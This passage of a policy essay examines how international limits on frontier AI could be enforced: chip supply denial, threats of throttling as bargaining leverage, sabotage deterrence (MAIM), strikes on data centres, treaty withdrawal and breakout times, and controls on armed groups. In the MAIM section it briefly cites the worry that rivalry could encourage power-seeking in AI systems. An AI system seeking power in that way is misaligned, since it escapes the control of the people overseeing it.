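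Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a coalition that controlled the whole supply chain could go further and halt production of new AI chips, because so few factories and suppliers exist. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a smaller, simpler factory would eventually be enough, though it would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre.

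Supply denial also has a weakness as a punishment, because a government can't threaten to withhold what it already withholds. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* answers that China already depends on American chips and is investing heavily in its own anyway. Renting would fit Huang's argument better than selling, since the United States can end a rental but can't recall a chip it has sold. But on Rhodium's figures, renting would leave the American advantage in 2027 at 7 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

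A threat to cut off supplies also depends on the officials who would carry it out. Rhodium cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its export-control bureau. The department restricted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after the case became a public scandal.

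### Trading pressure for a deal

Controls can also serve as leverage in negotiations. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, so that it can "trade throttling for pacing" in a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China is through controls on chips.

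The threat of throttling makes racing less attractive to China. Suppose China values a general race at 3 and mutual restraint at 2. If throttling would cut the value of the race to 1, China does better by accepting restraint. But this works only if the United States would stop throttling once China agreed. If the United States meant to keep its lead "as large as possible" whatever China did, as Amodei recommends, China would gain nothing by signing.

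China's position under a deal depends on what the deal limits. If both countries worked at half speed, China would be just as far behind in capability, but the gap would grow from seven months to 14 because each step would take twice as long. If both stopped at a fixed level of capability, Chinese companies could reach that level and catch up. Salib's premise is therefore a stronger objection to speed limits than to capability ceilings. However, the United States would lose its lead under a ceiling, so a government that cared mostly about winning would reject it.

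An earlier article, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. Neither would be ahead of the other in that lab, but both would have to share the technology they most want to keep for themselves.

The main risk of throttling is retaliation, especially through China's control of critical minerals. GZERO Media says that China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war was "massive" and effective, and that Trump backed down. China can also retaliate against American AI directly, because American data centres use many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV. Beijing has protested only mildly against new American tariffs but promised "all necessary measures" against proposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*.

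China can still cut supplies of critical minerals at short notice. In November 2026 its commerce ministry extended its suspension of export bans on some of these minerals, three days before the suspension was due to expire, but kept the licensing system that gives it this power. Mukherjee's column in Mint, *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, cites the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, who liken the US-China relationship to mutually assured destruction, since each country can hurt the other badly and so neither wants to start. They think this balance is fragile and could break suddenly.

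Salib's threat is harder to use because some American restrictions would take effect more slowly than Chinese retaliation. A ban on lithography machines would take years to hurt China, whereas a factory that runs out of a rare metal may have to stop within weeks. The fastest American option is to cut off rented chips, but each country that hosts the data centres has its own interests. According to ChinaTalk, a gradual, long-term restriction on lithography may be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. But it would also give Beijing less reason to make a deal quickly.

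### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten to wreck a dangerous project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance through superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage would deter such bids. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

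Sabotage can work quickly, but its effects may not last. Stuxnet, the best-known example, is a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, destroying about 1,000 by the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate. Iran replaced them within months and went on enriching uranium. Similarly, if someone corrupted a company's training run, the company could go back to its last clean copy of the model. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the victim would learn from each attack how to stop the next one.

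According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires red lines that states have clearly announced and can monitor, and threats that they are able and willing to carry out. Security at AI companies has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop armed groups from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. This conflicts with the advice to protect model weights from state hackers to help keep a secret project from catching up by theft. That level of security may also be impossible to maintain, since a company can't easily let in Chinese intelligence and keep out everyone else.

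*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if leaders believe in it beforehand, and that somebody may always fail to get the message. It adds that MAIM would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would let projects use fewer chips, making them harder to find and attack. MAIM might also make AI itself more dangerous, since each country would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals, which could encourage power-seeking in those systems. The paper accepts that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation too.

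Peter Wildeford made a different objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is easy to see, but a government would struggle to tell when a rival was close to a decisive advantage, or whether sabotage would delay the rival for long. The government might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply in their paper that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten each other's projects, and they want to build a stable arrangement on that basis. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja add that spies can already see a good deal of what AI companies do, and that states could treat fully automated AI research as the red line. This partly answers Wildeford, but AI companies are already automating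 more of their research every month, so governments would have to agree how much automation was too much.

An agreement could supply the red lines and monitoring that MAIM lacks, through its limits and its inspectors. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a known violator, whereas under MAIM alone each government has to guess when to act. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. He fears that a government may start a preventive war if it believes its rival is about to reach superintelligence, as some great powers did when they faced a similar threat.

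### Military strikes

Governments have bombed other countries' nuclear sites several times, and they still dispute how much this achieved. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had loaded its fuel. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Defenders of the attack say it ended Iraq's easiest route to plutonium, and Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

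Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disagrees in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear capability without a firm plan, and that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. The programme turned to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide. On this account, the attack delayed one route to the bomb but pushed Iraq to commit to another, which inspectors did not find for a decade.

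The strikes on Iran were much larger. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers hit Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Trump said the sites were "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years.

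Nobody could check these estimates properly, because Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA in July. Before the war, the agency had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the strikes, it could no longer say where all of it was. The conflict continued, and in September 2026 Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told NDTV that leaders still had "the war in Iran" to contend with.

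A large data centre would be an easier target than Fordow, since it usually stands above ground and needs outside power and cooling. Bombing it would destroy the chips but might not destroy the model, because someone could have copied the weights elsewhere. The builders could also replace the data centre fairly quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Chips would probably be harder to replace than buildings, so a strike would do more lasting damage if a ban on supplying chips followed it.

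Strikes are hardly usable against the states that matter most. China, Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre in any of them could start a nuclear war. Iran, or a country that hosts somebody else's secret project, would be easier to strike. But Iraq's and Iran's responses to past strikes suggest that an attacked government would hide its work better and expel inspectors, so the attacker would know less about the next project than about the one it destroyed.

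### Leaving an agreement

A state that wants to escape the limits could leave the agreement instead of cheating. Most arms control treaties let members leave after giving notice, and governments might not sign an AI agreement that didn't. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country usually can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the others consent. Finke argues that members who can't leave legally are more likely to break the rules.

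Finke proposes that members be able to lift their own limits on four months' notice. This should let them stay ahead of an outsider who was far behind but obtains enough chips to match the members' limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one frontier data centre took only about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. If the members had to wait a year, an outsider who built that fast could train models for eight months before they could respond.

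Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Finke cites, so most of them require longer. He assumes that the members can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchase of chips. If they tracked chips well, they would learn of the data centre earlier and could allow a longer notice period. He also assumes that they can't halt each other's computers remotely, though some proposals would allow this by giving each country a key to the others' chips.

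A notice period also protects the members who stay when another one leaves, and a longer period protects them better. The table shows how long the others would have to restart their own work if the leaver kept to the limits during a four-month notice period and then worked at full speed. The second row uses the gap China would have if it could not follow American work, which is 13 to 14 months according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

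| Who leaves | Breakout time after notice ends | Total warning |
|---|---|---|
| China, from 7 months behind | 7 months | 11 months |
| China, if it has nothing more to copy | about 14 months | about 18 months |
| Either country, if the two are level | none | 4 months |
| United States, from 7 months ahead | none | 4 months |

The notice period matters most to China, because the United States would already be ahead on the day it left the agreement. If Chinese companies needed six months to reassemble their teams and restart training, four months' notice would leave them two months further behind. China might therefore want a longer notice period than the United States, but both would want a short one if a non-member were about to overtake them. An agreement could set a longer period in general and a shorter one for that case.

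A state leaving the agreement could also use the notice period to design models, collect data and hire researchers, so that it could start training on the day the limits ended. If algorithms kept improving at the current rate during the agreement, after two years the state would need only about a ninth as much compute for the same result.

Members can lengthen breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal cut Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock, which raised the time it would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. For AI, members could keep chips in small groups with slow connections between them, so that a member that left would first have to rewire its data centres. They could also house some of their chips in other members' territory, though few governments would like that.

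North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how badly an exit clause can work. Under the treaty, a state must give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, soon after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice. According to Finke, the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

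The legal dispute had little practical effect. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other members had plenty of warning but could not agree on a response, partly because China and South Korea feared that North Korea would collapse. Because breakout under an AI agreement would take only months, its members would need to settle their response in advance. For example, the agreement could automatically release the other members from their limits as soon as one gave notice of withdrawal.

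Automatic release would protect the others, but a single departure would then restart the race. Finke tries to avoid this by giving members a legitimate way to relax the limits together. He suggests a fixed initial period in which members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. None of the older treaties he surveyed specified conditions that would end the treaty entirely.

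### Armed groups and the states around them

Armed groups don't sign treaties, so any agreement has to work through governments and companies. The closest model is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution bars all UN members from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to outlaw attempts to get them and to control the relevant materials, including at their borders. These duties bind even states that never joined the weapons treaties.

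Security Council Resolution 1540 has done more to spread laws than to enforce them. States decide for themselves which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and a committee collects their reports but can't punish anyone. An AI version would be even harder to enforce, because border guards can intercept a drum of chemicals but not a file. It would have to put most of the duties on the few companies that train dangerous models or rent out large amounts of compute.

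Cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they want the chips for, as banks do with new clients. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks, probably because most of the proposals concern states. The checks would stop a known group from renting many chips, but they would do little about a group that ran a downloaded model on a few machines of its own. Rules on releasing model weights would matter more against such a group.

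Washington and Beijing already have some of the means to make rules about who can use frontier models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (Mark MacCarthy, 2026) describes how the US government uses export controls to decide which American models the public may have. China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users, and could adapt its existing review of AI content to cover safety. Each government is mainly worried that the other will use its models for cyberattacks. But keeping a model closed also denies it to armed groups, so the two governments could agree on which capabilities should require a model's weights to stay private, even if they don't trust each other much.

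Such a rule would have costs, especially for companies that depend on open models. MacCarthy reports that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models. A limit that applied only to models that tested above a set level of danger would not affect most of this use. Other countries would have to adopt the same limit for it to work.

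A duty on states helps least when a state can't or won't carry it out. Some governments, such as Somalia's, can't control the groups on their territory, and they need money and training more than punishment. Others shelter or sponsor a group. In 1999 the Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban to make them hand over Osama bin Laden, but they still had not done so when al-Qaida attacked the United States two years later. Libya did give up two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, but only after seven years of sanctions.

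Slow sanctions would not stop a sponsor from passing model weights to an armed group, which it could do in an afternoon and then deny. Iran could give Hezbollah a model without leaving much evidence, and Russia or China could veto any Security Council action. The threat of punishment might still restrain a sponsor if investigators could trace the model, for instance through hidden marks that differ from copy to copy. Otherwise the best protection is to keep the weights from the sponsor, which depends on the security of the companies that hold them.
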